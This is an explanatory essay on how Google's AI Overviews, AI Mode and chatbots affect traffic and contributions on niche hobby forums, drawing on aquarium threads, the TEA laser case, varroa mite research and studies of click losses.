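# AI search summaries and niche hobby forums: traffic, contributions and the knowledge they hold

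## What do hobby forums do, and how do AI answers reach their readers?

A hobby forum is a public, searchable discussion site where enthusiasts of one pursuit ask, answer and archive questions. Aquarium keepers, bonsai growers and clock repairers run such forums, mostly with volunteer labour, and search engines have long led other people to their old threads. Since late 2022, those people have also been able to get answers written by AI software, often based on text that hobbyists posted. People who run forums want to know whether these answers draw readers and contributors away. The question also matters to anyone who relies on specialist advice, and to AI companies, whose future models will need fresh text to learn from. Direct evidence on small independent forums is thin. Most researchers have studied much bigger sites, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow.

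### A tank of dying fish

When fish die in a new aquarium, the usual cause is ammonia, which they excrete. Bacteria turn it into nitrite, which is also poisonous, and then into much less harmful nitrate, but they need several weeks to grow. A beginner searching for the problem might find *I Have A New Tank And All Of My Fish Keep Dying!*, a thread on fishforums.net. In it, a keeper called Krystal reports that her tap water has no ammonia but a nitrite reading of 0.25. One member recommends a water conditioner called Prime and more movement at the water's surface to raise the oxygen level. Two members then argue about whether Prime makes nitrite harmless or only relieves the symptoms. Both have repeatedly asked the manufacturer, but neither has received a clear answer.

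Krystal later comes back with an update. A shop assistant had suggested looking for anything poisonous in the tank, so she removed a twist tie that held a silk plant together and changed 90 percent of the water. Her two remaining guppies recovered within days. She blames the twist tie for the death of her fighter fish and three other guppies, though the water change would also have flushed out ammonia and nitrite. She then asks four new questions, and another member answers each of them.

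If the same beginner typed the question into Google today, an AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's ordinary results, would probably name ammonia, recommend a test kit and water changes, and link to a few pages, perhaps including Krystal's thread. That is decent advice for most beginners, and many would stop there, but others would click through to the sources. In *Google's AI is still broken*, a fellow fish keeper explains to Colin_T that a small grey link icon at the end of a generated passage opens the site behind it, and that a list of further sources usually appears at the top right.

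### How a forum renews itself

Krystal's thread is a conversation, but it also advertises the forum to people who find it through search. A few of these readers register, often because the thread almost fits their own case. Some of them ask a question, and a handful of those who ask start answering other people after a year or two of keeping fish successfully. Their answers stay public, where later searchers find them.

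If any step in this chain fails, the later ones weaken. People who never visit the site can't register, and experts have nothing to answer if no one asks questions. A forum without new answers slowly stops matching what people search for, such as new products, new equipment and species that have just reached the shops. The thread *New Aquarium*, also on fishforums.net, shows several of these steps on one page. One keeper has found 2 parts per million of ammonia in the tap water. A second tests their own tap, finds 0.25 to 0.50, searches Google, then suggests a product and asks for opinions. Other members disagree about how to prepare replacement water. One lets it stand overnight, while another mixes warm and cold to the right temperature and adds conditioner. People also read old threads carefully. In *Fish keep dying*, on Aquaria Central, a member who has just read the whole exchange congratulates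 the newcomer and remarks on how few beginners follow the advice they get.

Search engines supply almost 78 percent of Wikipedia's incoming traffic, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025). A hobby forum's overall share may well be lower because its regulars come straight to the site, but newcomers have no such habit. A forum also can't easily make up for lost readers by recruiting harder among the rest. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that volunteer communities must attract and retain new contributors to last. In its controlled experiment across 27 non-English Wikipedias, a homepage built to help newcomers get started produced modest gains.

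A visit is different from a contribution, which is a question, answer, comment or correction posted in public. Most visitors never post, and researchers call these people lurkers. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 search visitors a month, of whom 50 register, 20 ask a question and 2 eventually become regular answerers. AI answers then take away 4,000 of those visitors. If the 4,000 only wanted one number, such as the safe level of ammonia, hardly any of them would have registered, so the forum loses 40 percent of its traffic but almost none of its posts. If they were worried beginners like Krystal, the forum could lose most of its 20 questions, a much larger fall than the 40 percent fall in traffic.

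The people who answer questions this year joined years ago, and they will keep posting for a while whatever happens to search traffic. *Feedback loops of attention in peer production* (Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman, 2009) analysed hundreds of millions of contributions to YouTube and the link-sharing site Digg. Very active users supplied a disproportionate share of the content, and the more people had contributed, the more likely they were to continue. That should keep a forum's post count up for some time after its visits fall. But people who stopped receiving attention also tended to stop contributing. Attention on Digg and YouTube means votes and views, while a fish expert may care more about a grateful reply from one keeper, so the result applies only loosely to forums. If it does apply, the loss of newcomers would eventually cause the experts to lose interest too.

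### Chatbots, AI Overviews and AI Mode

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a standalone chatbot that people use instead of a search engine, in November 2022. At first it answered only from its training data, the text that engineers run through a model before release, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The finished model has no collection of pages to search. An aquarium thread from 2009 may have shifted those numbers very slightly, but the model keeps no record of which thread did so, so it has no source to link to. A reply posted after training ended has no influence on the model.

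With retrieval, the software searches for current pages when a question comes in, copies passages from them into the model's input, and has the model write an answer using those passages. It keeps the pages' addresses, so it can link to them. A correction that a forum member posts this week can appear in an answer next week if a search engine has indexed the page by then. The same thread can contribute to an AI answer through training or retrieval, and a site owner can refuse one without the other. Since September 2023, Google has let sites keep their text out of the training of its Gemini models, but doing so doesn't remove them from its AI Overviews.

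Chatbots now use retrieval too, but they still seldom send users to other sites. Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, reports in *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) that about 6.8 percent of US ChatGPT prompts produced citations in May 2026, up from 1.6 percent eleven months earlier. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) quotes figures on referrals, which are visits that reach a site through a link elsewhere. About 31.1 percent of Google searches produce a referral, compared with only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions. One session can contain many questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

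Google builds each AI Overview from pages it retrieves from its search index and lists them as sources, as Liu explains. An overview appears without the searcher asking for it, when Google's systems predict that it will help. Forum posts are among the pages used. In its post *AI Overviews*, about the feature's embarrassing first weeks, Google praised forums as a source of authentic first-hand information, but conceded that they had also led the feature to advise sticking cheese to pizza with glue.

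Google began testing AI search summaries on volunteers in May 2023. On May 14, 2024, *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) announced an expanded version, which began reaching all US users that day. Google extended it to the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil on August 15, 2024 (*New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*). By July 2026, Similarweb found overviews on 43 percent of US searches, up from 15 percent a year earlier. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports this figure alongside one of about 48 percent from Semrush, another analytics firm, and notes that the rate is higher for searches that seek information. Neither firm gives a separate figure for hobby questions, though questions such as "why are my fish dying" belong to that category.

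AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which lets users ask follow-up questions about the generated answer. US users got access in May 2025 and most of the world on August 21, 2025. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) reports more than a billion monthly users and queries three times as long as ordinary searches. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode handled just under 7 percent of Google searches in Similarweb's October data, and that the number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

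Those longer sessions matter for forums because forum threads also offer back-and-forth. When tribal golem, a member of MonsterFishKeepers, reported that every new fish died in a tank that had run for years and tested clean, the first person to reply doubted the test kit. They asked what brand it was, whether it used strips or liquid, and whether the readings came from before or after the deaths. A beginner reading an overview gets no such questions, but in AI Mode they can at least volunteer the details and try again.

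### Telling the effect of AI from everything else

If a forum falls from 200 posts a day before AI Overviews to 170 a year later, some members may have left for other reasons, so the drop alone doesn't measure the overviews' effect. Researchers mostly use two methods to separate that effect from other causes.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Take two invented forums:

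| | Posts a day before | Posts a day after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, which overviews can cite | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| Forum B, which overviews never cite | 100 | 90 | −10 |

Forum B lost 10 posts a day without any overviews. Subtracting that from A's loss gives an estimated effect of −20 posts a day. This assumes that A would have lost as many posts as B if the overviews had never come. If B lost posts because its owner began to charge a fee, the assumption fails and the estimate is wrong. The estimate also depends on the scale. B shrank by 10 percent, and if A had done the same without the overviews, it would have ended at 180 posts, which makes the effect −10. Careful researchers therefore check that the two groups moved together before the change, and try more than one scale.

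A comparison forum that Google's AI overviews leave out is hard to find. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found one inside Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic communities. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but bars them from its overviews, so they can serve as the comparison for the rest of the site.

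In a randomised experiment, researchers might recruit 2,000 volunteers and hide AI Overviews from a randomly chosen half. If, over a month, the thousand people who see overviews click through to outside sites 2,400 times and the other thousand click 3,000 times, overviews have reduced clicks by 600, or 20 percent. The researchers don't have to assume parallel trends, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits that no one thought to measure. Two such experiments on AI Overviews exist, and both found substantial click losses. But a month of browsing data can't show whether a forum will still have people to answer questions in three years. To study that, researchers depend on methods like difference-in-differences and the assumptions they require.

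### Two rival predictions

Zhang and colleagues describe two effects that an AI answer might have on the sites it draws on. Under the replacement effect, the answer satisfies readers, so they don't visit the source. Under the discovery effect, it shows readers a source they would not otherwise have found. Zhang and colleagues expect replacement to dominate where a summary is enough, as with facts that anyone can check, and discovery to dominate where the value lies in the full discussion, as with opinions and lived experience. Hobby forums hold plenty of both kinds of content, including skill that is hard to put into words and advice that experienced hobbyists dispute.

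Fish keepers themselves have argued that AI answers replace visits to websites. In *AI overviews*, a MonsterFishKeepers thread, one member complains that the shortened list of results takes away the chance to do one's own research. News offers a precedent for the opposing view, that summaries help readers discover sites. When Google News shut down in Spain in December 2014, news consumption there fell by roughly 20 percent instead of simply shifting to the newspapers' own sites, which suggests that the aggregator had been finding readers for publishers. The comparison is limited, though, because Google News showed a headline and a sentence or two, while an AI Overview gives a complete answer.

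Both effects can occur on the same thread in the same week. Suppose that 100 people see an overview that cites Krystal's thread. Thirty who would have clicked on it in the old results no longer do, and ten who would never have scrolled far enough to find it now click. The forum loses 20 visits overall. Whether it also loses a future answerer depends on which of those forty people would stay on the forum after visiting.

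## What do hobby forums know that a summary may leave out?

If an overview contained everything useful in Krystal's thread, readers would lose nothing by stopping there, whatever the forum lost. This is nearly true for a question like the safe level of ammonia. But a short answer can easily leave out the part that matters when a skill is hard to describe, or when advice is right in one place and wrong in another.

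### The laser that nobody could build from the article

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) traces the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that we can know more than we can tell. For example, you can pick out a friend in a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe their face well enough for a stranger to do the same.

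The standard case comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a small, fairly cheap gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Someone who had already built one could put together the simple version in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the design reached seven British laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from articles and internal reports alone, though several physicists had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited one with a working laser, telephoned its staff, or taken on someone who had worked there.

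Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, which readers of articles had missed. A longer wire has more inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current more strongly, and with too much inductance the laser wouldn't fire. Visitors had seen a metal frame that held the heavy capacitor up beside the electrode. People working from the circuit diagram, which was correct, naturally stood the capacitor on the bench.

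Once someone has noticed the wire, a single sentence can describe it. I suspect much so-called tacit knowledge is just as easy to describe, but nobody wrote it down because nobody realised it mattered. The laboratories also kept some details secret because they were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Hobbyists have fewer reasons to hold back. Neither a forum nor an AI answer can convey the knowledge that remains, such as the feel of a sharp plane cutting cleanly.

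### What a thread can carry

A photograph of the laser would have shown the frame. Collins suspected that laboratory etiquette let visitors remember what they saw but not photograph it. Hobbyists often post photographs, and other members can spot details the poster didn't think to mention.

They also post build logs, which describe a project stage by stage with the mistakes left in. The laser shows how useful such a log can be. One version needed a pair of curved metal electrodes, and the laboratory that designed them passed on equations for the curve, along with the impression that the machining had to be extremely precise. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had cut the shapes roughly from templates and finished them with a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could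 have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. A summary of the published literature would have repeated the equations, while a public log of the banister-rail laser would have shown that such precise machining was unnecessary.

Later, a journal published unusually full instructions for one of these lasers, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that wanted to follow them first phoned the people who wrote them to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. A conversation like that on a forum is public, so later builders can read it too.

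Forum members also diagnose problems by asking questions. In *The Honey Factory*, a thread on the poultry site BackYardChickens, a newcomer describes losing a first colony of bees in the winter of 2021. Two days at 65 to 70 degrees Fahrenheit had brought the bees out, and then the temperature fell to about 30. The newcomer blames humidity and asks for other opinions. One reply begins, "Where are you located?" A beginner may not know that location matters and so may leave it out of a search.

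Forums also hold reports of failure, which manufacturers have little reason to publish. In *Death by Waterchange*, HarleyK tells other members of MonsterFishKeepers about fish that fell ill after a routine water change. The water conditioner was almost six years old. Nobody had worked on the pipes, so HarleyK rules out copper. The fish recovered after a second water change in which, by this account, only the conditioner was different, so HarleyK concludes that the old conditioner must have been to blame. HarleyK's lesson is to buy no more than you can use in a year. A summary would probably keep only that rule, but the post also gives the reasoning, so a reader can see its weakness, which is that the tap water itself may have changed between the two water changes.

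### Should beekeepers treat for mites?

Contested advice is advice on which experienced practitioners disagree, often because their conditions differ. Beekeepers, for example, disagree about how to deal with the varroa mite, a parasite that breeds in the sealed cells where young bees develop and infects them with deformed wing virus. The mite moved from Asian honeybees to the Western honeybee in the 1950s and has since killed millions of colonies. Most beekeepers in Europe and North America kill the mites with chemicals such as oxalic acid, formic acid or the synthetic compound amitraz. Treatment-free beekeepers refuse, hoping their bees will develop resistance. *A survey of UK beekeeper's Varroa treatment habits* (Valentine and Martin, 2023) found that 21 percent of 2,856 respondents didn't treat, against government advice, and 6 percent hadn't treated for at least six years.

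The case for treating colonies is strong. In *A longitudinal experiment demonstrates that honey bee colonies managed organically*, Underwood, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) set up 288 colonies on eight farms in Pennsylvania and West Virginia. They managed a third conventionally, with amitraz every autumn, a third with organic-approved chemicals, and a third with no chemicals. Every colony received a queen whose mother's colony had gone untreated for at least seven years, which should have helped the chemical-free group. By the end, one of the 96 chemical-free colonies was alive, compared with 29 conventional and 38 organic colonies. The treated colonies also made about twice as much honey.

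Hobbyists' own records also link treatment to better winter survival. Gray, Goslee and colleagues (2024), in *Effective pest management approaches can mitigate honey bee (Apis mellifera) colony winter*, analysed 3,047 survey responses from Pennsylvania, 79 percent of them from people with five colonies or fewer. On average, 56 percent of colonies survived the winter in apiaries that treated, compared with 31 percent in those that didn't. People who treat may also be more careful in other ways, so the survey alone can't prove that treatment caused the difference. Underwood and colleagues' experiment removes most of that doubt, although their three groups also differed in equipment and winter feeding.

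The same advice would be wrong for many beekeepers on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. *Coevolution stabilizes the honey bee–Varroa destructor–virus system on islands* (Brettell, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened after the mite arrived there in 2007. A University of Hawaii survey soon found that 65 percent of 419 colonies had died, and almost all beekeepers began to treat. Around 2014, several of them noticed that wild colonies were surviving without treatment, so they collected swarms from these colonies and stopped treating. By 2025, 70 percent of managed colonies on Oahu received no treatment, compared with 8 percent on the Big Island, where the mite is also present. On both islands, 70 percent of beekeepers reported losing less than a fifth of their colonies in a year.

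The Oahu bees had evolved to find the mites. When researchers put mites into sealed cells in 24 long-untreated colonies, the workers removed 67 percent of the infested young, compared with 17 percent of the young in cells without added mites. Several things made this easier on Oahu than it would be in Pennsylvania. Hawaii has banned imports of live bees since 1908, so imported bees don't dilute the local stock. In 2015 the island had about 600 managed colonies and many thousands of wild ones, so a new queen probably mates mostly with males from surviving wild colonies. Bees and mites also breed all year round there, which speeds up selection. The trait depends on the queen. When researchers put a non-resistant queen into a resistant colony, the mites eventually overwhelmed it.

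Results from Southern California fall somewhere between the two. Chong-Echavez and Baer (2026), in *Varroa mite resistance in a hybrid honey bee (Apis mellifera) population*, followed 236 colonies for four years. Local hybrid bees carried an average of 1.26 mites per 100 adult bees, compared with 4.83 in colonies with commercial queens. Mite counts passed the usual treatment threshold in 35 of 245 inspections of the hybrids and 187 of 400 inspections of the commercial colonies. But the researchers treated any colony that passed the threshold, so it remains unknown how the hybrids would do without treatment.

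For beekeepers elsewhere who want to stop, much depends on how they do it. Gary Brook, in *Varroa treatment-free colony losses in the European honey bee (Apis mellifera)*, groups the published cases by method:

| How beekeepers stopped treating | Average winter losses | Losses in treated comparison colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bees, left almost entirely alone | Most dead within three years | Not given |
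| Ordinary bees, normal care, no mite control | 27–28% | 18% |
| Ordinary bees, non-chemical mite control in the first summer, then new queens from low-mite colonies | 17% | 23% |
| Bees that already showed resistance | 6–13% | 8–19% |

Brook's conclusion that official advice against going treatment-free is misplaced seems too strong. Brook's review appears on a campaign site for resistant bees, the third row is based on a single group of beekeepers, and one case in the second row began with two colonies. Still, the pattern makes sense and fits what happened in Hawaii.

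*How Honey Bee Colonies Survive in the Wild* (Loftus, Smith and Seeley, 2016) compared untreated colonies in small hives, free to swarm, with colonies in large hives whose keepers prevented swarming. Over two years the small-hive colonies had fewer mites and survived better. One reason, according to *Natural selection, selective breeding, and the evolution of resistance of honeybees*, is that a departing swarm takes about 35 percent of the colony's mites with it. It also takes around half the workers, so beekeepers who want honey have a reason to prevent swarming.

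A beginner in Pennsylvania with two hives of bought bees should treat for mites. A beekeeper on Oahu with a local swarm probably doesn't need to. Someone in Britain who can get mite-resistant queens nearby and will count mites through the summer has a reasonable case for trying to go without treatment, though mites from a collapsing hive can spread to the neighbours' colonies. An AI answer that recommends treatment would serve most readers well. If it added only that some beekeepers succeed without treatment, the Pennsylvanian could decide not to treat and lose both hives.

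Woodworkers run into the same problem on a smaller scale when they ask how big a gap to leave around a drawer front. Solid wood swells across the grain in damp air. An oak front 200 millimetres high might grow by two or three millimetres between a dry winter and a humid summer, so a drawer that fits in January can jam in August. A cabinetmaker in a desert town can leave a much smaller gap, and woodworkers in different climates could have a long argument about the right size before anyone mentions humidity.

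### What one thread loses in a short summary

In *Fish death after water change*, on Aquaria Central, a keeper's fish fall ill after every water change. Someone replies that they suspect the tap water and lists things to test for. Readers of a two-sentence summary might learn that chlorine or chloramine in tap water often kills fish after a water change, and that they should test the water and use a conditioner. That advice is sensible, but it leaves out a good deal. The first two omissions listed below come from this thread and the others from similar ones.

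- The local conditions. The keeper's water had always been excellent, but there had been several flash floods that year, which is a good reason to suspect the tap. A reader who has had no floods has less reason. The keeper also posts a photograph of a water sample and asks whether a brother's swimming-pool chlorine tester is accurate enough for an aquarium.
- The later correction. The keeper returns with an update: the water has passed its tests, including the one for chlorine. But each time the fish fell ill, tiny air bubbles had clung to everything in the tank, including their fins. The earlier reply had mentioned dissolved gas, last on its list and after a "maybe". Someone who reads only the first half of the thread would go and buy more conditioner.
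- The dissenting reply. In *Chlorine poisoning?*, on MonsterFishKeepers, one member thinks the deaths in a 300-gallon tank sound very much like a chlorine spike. Another disagrees. Chlorine strong enough to kill fish would almost certainly have killed the tank's useful bacteria as well, and there was no sign of that. The objection gives other readers something they can check in their own tanks.
- The poster's record. In *Dead Fish One After One After One*, a member always doubles or triples the dose of conditioner, while other keepers warn that overdosing can use up the oxygen in the water. It helps to know who is talking. On the same site, the header beside one critic of Google's overviews shows that this member joined in March 2019, has posted 4,599 messages and lives in Manitoba. Post counts reward talkative people as well as skilled ones, but they are better than nothing.
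- The clarifying question. "Where are you located?" contains no facts about bees, so a summary has nothing to copy from it. It may still be the most useful line in the thread.

An AI system could handle all of this. A chatbot that read the whole thread could easily report the bubbles, and a careful one would start its answer to the varroa question by asking where the hives are. Details are lost mostly because a long discussion is condensed into a few sentences for a reader who typed only a few words.

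### Knowledge that starts with hobbyists

In *Are Forums Making a Comeback in 2026?*, a discussion started by a forum owner called salvaje, customers of the forum software XenForo debate whether forums add anything to what manufacturers publish. One member says that when a new car comes out, AI can immediately read the data the manufacturer releases, and forums only repeat it. Another answers that carmakers license their service manuals to dealers for a high price instead of putting them online, and don't publish which seats from other cars will fit or whether the previous engine's exhaust headers will. A third wonders whether a model could work out which seats fit by comparing bolt spacings across hundreds of manuals. Perhaps it could, but it would need access to the manuals. These people run forums, so most of them have a stake in the answer.

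Better evidence comes from research on what the MIT economist Eric von Hippel calls user innovation, in which people improve or invent the products they use. Nikolaus Franke and Sonali Shah's *How communities support innovative activities* (2003) examined sports communities, including glider pilots and canyoners. Members often built prototypes of new equipment with help from fellow members and shared the results freely. These were clubs of serious enthusiasts, not online forums, but they shared help and designs much as forum members do.

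Von Hippel also collected figures showing that nearly all the inventive users sampled in scientific instruments, industrial equipment and board sports had produced only one major innovation, including all seven in skateboarding, snowboarding and windsurfing. Posting on Digg and YouTube, by contrast, is concentrated among a few users. If hobby forums resemble both, a few regulars write most of the posts, but the new ideas come from many people who may each have only one to offer. A forum that kept its regulars but lost its occasional posters could still look active while gaining far fewer new ideas.

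The research on mites began partly with hobbyists and small-scale beekeepers. The Oahu beekeepers stopped treating because of what they had seen in their own area, and the study that confirmed resistance in five colonies came years later, in 2019. In California, the question started in conversations with beekeepers, who kept reporting that local bees survived with fewer treatments. "This question did not start in the lab", Boris Baer told Bernstein (2026), in *SoCal honeybees can fend off deadly mites*. *Using Citizen Science to Scout Honey Bee Colonies That Naturally Survive Varroa* describes an online survey that asked beekeepers around the world to report untreated colonies that had survived. It gathered 195 reports of groups of five to thirty managed colonies and 29 of larger groups. Scientists still have to check such reports, but without the beekeepers they might not know where to look.

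### Forums also preserve error

Some of the most pointed criticism of hobby knowledge comes from reptile keeping. *Folklore husbandry and a philosophical model for the design of captive management* (Arbuckle, 2013) uses the term "folklore husbandry" for methods that become standard without proper evaluation, often because "it has always been done that way". Both zoos and private keepers use such methods. For example, some keepers chop up food for plant-eating animals, which takes time. Plowman and colleagues tested this practice in 2008 and found none of the supposed benefits, and in some situations chopping was a bad idea.

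Advice that sounds sensible can also fail. Two researchers gave climbing structures to a lizard that regularly climbs in the wild, and found no effect on a range of welfare and behavioural measures. After moving a hog-nosed snake from newspaper to a mixture of sand, soil and bark, Arbuckle thought it became more active and burrowed a little, but calls this an untested anecdote. Forums contain thousands of such anecdotes, and the people posting them usually don't mention that they are untested.

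The damage comes mainly from dogmatism. If keepers insist on one correct method and condemn the others, nobody tries anything else, and they may settle for a method that keeps an animal alive when another would keep it healthier. Repetition makes this worse. If one keeper tries something in 2006 and fifty others pass it on over the next decade, a reader, or an AI model learning from the archive, may count fifty-one experiences instead of one.

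Arbuckle thinks keepers can still use folklore when nothing better exists. Many species have lived and bred for years under folklore methods, and people must feed their animals today, whether or not scientists have tested them. Arbuckle ranks direct experiments on captive animals as the best source of advice, followed by inferences from how the species lives in the wild, and then folklore.

An AI answer could do this sorting well. Faunalytics' *From Folklore To Facts* describes a review of peer-reviewed experiments in which researchers changed part of a captive reptile's environment and measured its welfare. Few hobbyists will go looking for those papers. A system that can search both journals and forums could tell a keeper that most people recommend a certain practice but the only experiment found no benefit, which many threads don't do. It can also save a worried beginner from reading pages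 of arguments. Even in the MonsterFishKeepers thread attacking AI Overviews, one member concedes that they may be decent for condensing a single source or pointing people to better ones. None of this shows how often current answers about specialist hobbies are right.

In the same thread, the opening poster complains about a newer problem in which members put other people's questions to ChatGPT and paste in the replies. The poster argues that the person asking could have done that alone and presumably came to the forum for somebody's experience. Some members who do this admit where the text came from, but if others don't, later readers will have no way to tell a chatbot's answer from a keeper's.

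## How many clicks do AI summaries take from websites?

Four research teams have estimated how much traffic websites lose to Google's AI Overviews. Their estimates run from about 5 percent to almost 50 percent, mostly because they counted different things. Three followed people's clicks to websites of every kind, and one counted visits to Wikipedia. None sampled hobby forums, where the loss matters because a reader who stops at the summary misses any later correction or dissenting reply.

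### A month of browsing

The Pew Research Center logged the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. It published its first results that July, and Fortune (2025) reported them as proof that the summaries were "eating search", a stronger claim than Pew's own researchers made. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the panel's 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source listed inside the summary on only about 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with a summary and 16 percent of pages without one.

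Google shows overviews more often for longer queries, queries that open with a question word, and queries with both a noun and a verb, so pages with and without overviews come from different kinds of search. This makes their click rates hard to compare directly, because someone who asks how many litres are in a gallon, for example, probably wouldn't click on anything, with or without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for these query features and for each person's general tendency to click.

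The model works in odds, the number of visits with a click divided by the number without. The raw figures give odds of 8 to 92 with an overview and 15 to 85 without, so the odds roughly halve. The model's estimate for a very short query is −0.68 on a logarithmic scale, which also roughly halves the odds (*e* to the power −0.68 is 0.51). But the gap narrows as queries get longer. For "why do my fish die after every water change", which has nine words, a question word, a noun and a verb, the estimates add up to −0.26, so the odds are only about 23 percent lower. Two of the three adjustments in that sum are too imprecise to rely on, and with only the one for length, the odds are about 40 percent lower. Beginners on hobby forums often write questions like this, so the headline figure may exaggerate what forums lose on each search.

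Another weakness is that Pew's software didn't save the results pages, so the researchers reran the searches on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the originals. If a page had dropped out of the results by then, a click on it would not have been counted. Some searches must also have gained or lost an overview, which mixes searches with and without overviews and probably makes the gap in clicks look smaller than it was. Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that overviews caused the gap.

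### Half a million Wikipedia articles

To get closer to cause and effect, researchers need something that overviews didn't touch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia's other languages. Overviews became standard for US searchers in May 2024 but reached the European Union only in March 2025, so German and French articles can stand in for what would otherwise have happened to English ones. The October 2026 version of the study works like this:

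1. For each article, take the monthly number of visits that came straight from an outside search engine. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes these counts.
2. Match every English article with the German or French article on the same subject. This gives 499,927 English-German pairs and 530,873 English-French pairs.
3. Compare the five months before the launch, December 2023 to April 2024, with the eight months from May to December 2024.
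4. Work out how far the English article fell beyond what its twin would predict.

This is difference-in-differences in percentages instead of raw numbers, because English articles get far more traffic.

Across all the pairs, search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German edition and 4.82 percent relative to the French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the average loss at about 100 million search visits a month. This estimate excludes any further articles those visitors would have opened, and clicks from one article to another make up about 40 percent of Wikipedia's traffic.

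The method assumes that traffic in the different languages would otherwise have moved in parallel, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this in several ways. When they pretended that the launch had happened in March 2024, they found no fall, so English traffic wasn't already sliding. They also found that the result holds if the gap between the languages drifted each month, for unrelated reasons, by up to 40 percent of its largest jump before the launch, or 35 percent for French. They consider this a large margin, but it looks more modest given that a monthly drift as big as that earlier jump would leave the result in doubt.

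An earlier version of the same study found a fall of about 15 percent. It used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese articles for comparison, and it counted all page views instead of visits from search. The choice of languages seems to matter most. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied the new method to 315,054 English-Japanese pairs, they found a fall of 16.53 percent. They ended that comparison in July 2024 because Japan got overviews in August. They trust the German and French figures more, since the Japanese edition has a very different audience and the comparison covers only three months after the launch. That is reasonable, but the gap between 5 and 17 percent shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison group.

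The results are also harder to apply to hobby forums because the study leaves out the most obscure articles, which are the ones most like an old thread about a rare fish. Wikimedia doesn't publish monthly counts below ten, and the study keeps only pairs with a published count in every month before the launch.

### Hiding the overview at random

In the first of the two randomised experiments, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited American desktop users of the Chrome browser through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants installed a browser extension and kept it for two weeks in January and February 2026. According to the trade news site PPC Land, 3,710 people began the screening survey and 1,065 joined the study. Those removed included 19 people who rated search quality for Google. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about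 1,500 participants in their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

Google was unchanged for 396 of the participants. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Afterwards, more than 95 percent of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

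When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, compared with 0.62 among people whose overviews the extension had hidden. The revised paper of June 2026 gives this as a fall of 39.8 percent, compared with 38 percent in the April draft. The share of these searches that ended without a visit to any outside website, known as zero-click searches, rose from 54 to 73 percent, a relative increase of 34.5 percent. Clicks on advertisements didn't change.

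Agarwal and Sen counted clicks from anywhere on the results page, including links inside the overview, so their figure already accounts for any clicks that websites gain from being linked there. They wrote in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that these links supplied only about 8 percent of all clicks.

In more than half of the searches, there was no overview for the extension to hide. On those searches, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate, with 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April draft. If the extension had changed people's habits in some other way, a difference should have appeared there too.

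Some websites lose more than others:

- Almost the whole effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, which is where Google put more than 87 percent of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. Google chose the positions, though, so the searches themselves may differ.
- With an overview at the top, clicks on the first ordinary result dropped from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Lower results lost fewer clicks, mainly because they had fewer to lose.
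- Searches for information, 71 percent of the total, lost 0.26 clicks each. For searches aimed at reaching a particular site, Agarwal and Sen couldn't tell the effect from zero. A regular who types a forum's name into Google will probably still arrive, while a stranger with a sick fish may not.
- In the April draft, people older than 37 lost about 0.32 clicks per search and younger people about 0.18. A forum with a middle-aged readership might therefore lose more than average.

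AI overviews account for only some of the Google searches that end without a click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that up to 68 percent of US Google searches ended this way in early 2026. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, which covers searches with and without overviews, the share was 60 percent for people who saw Google as usual and 50 percent for people whose overviews the extension had hidden.

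People with overviews also didn't rate their searches any higher. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and matching scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. This suggests that the benefit of overviews is too small for people to notice when it disappears. Overviews may still help, since a survey like this can easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

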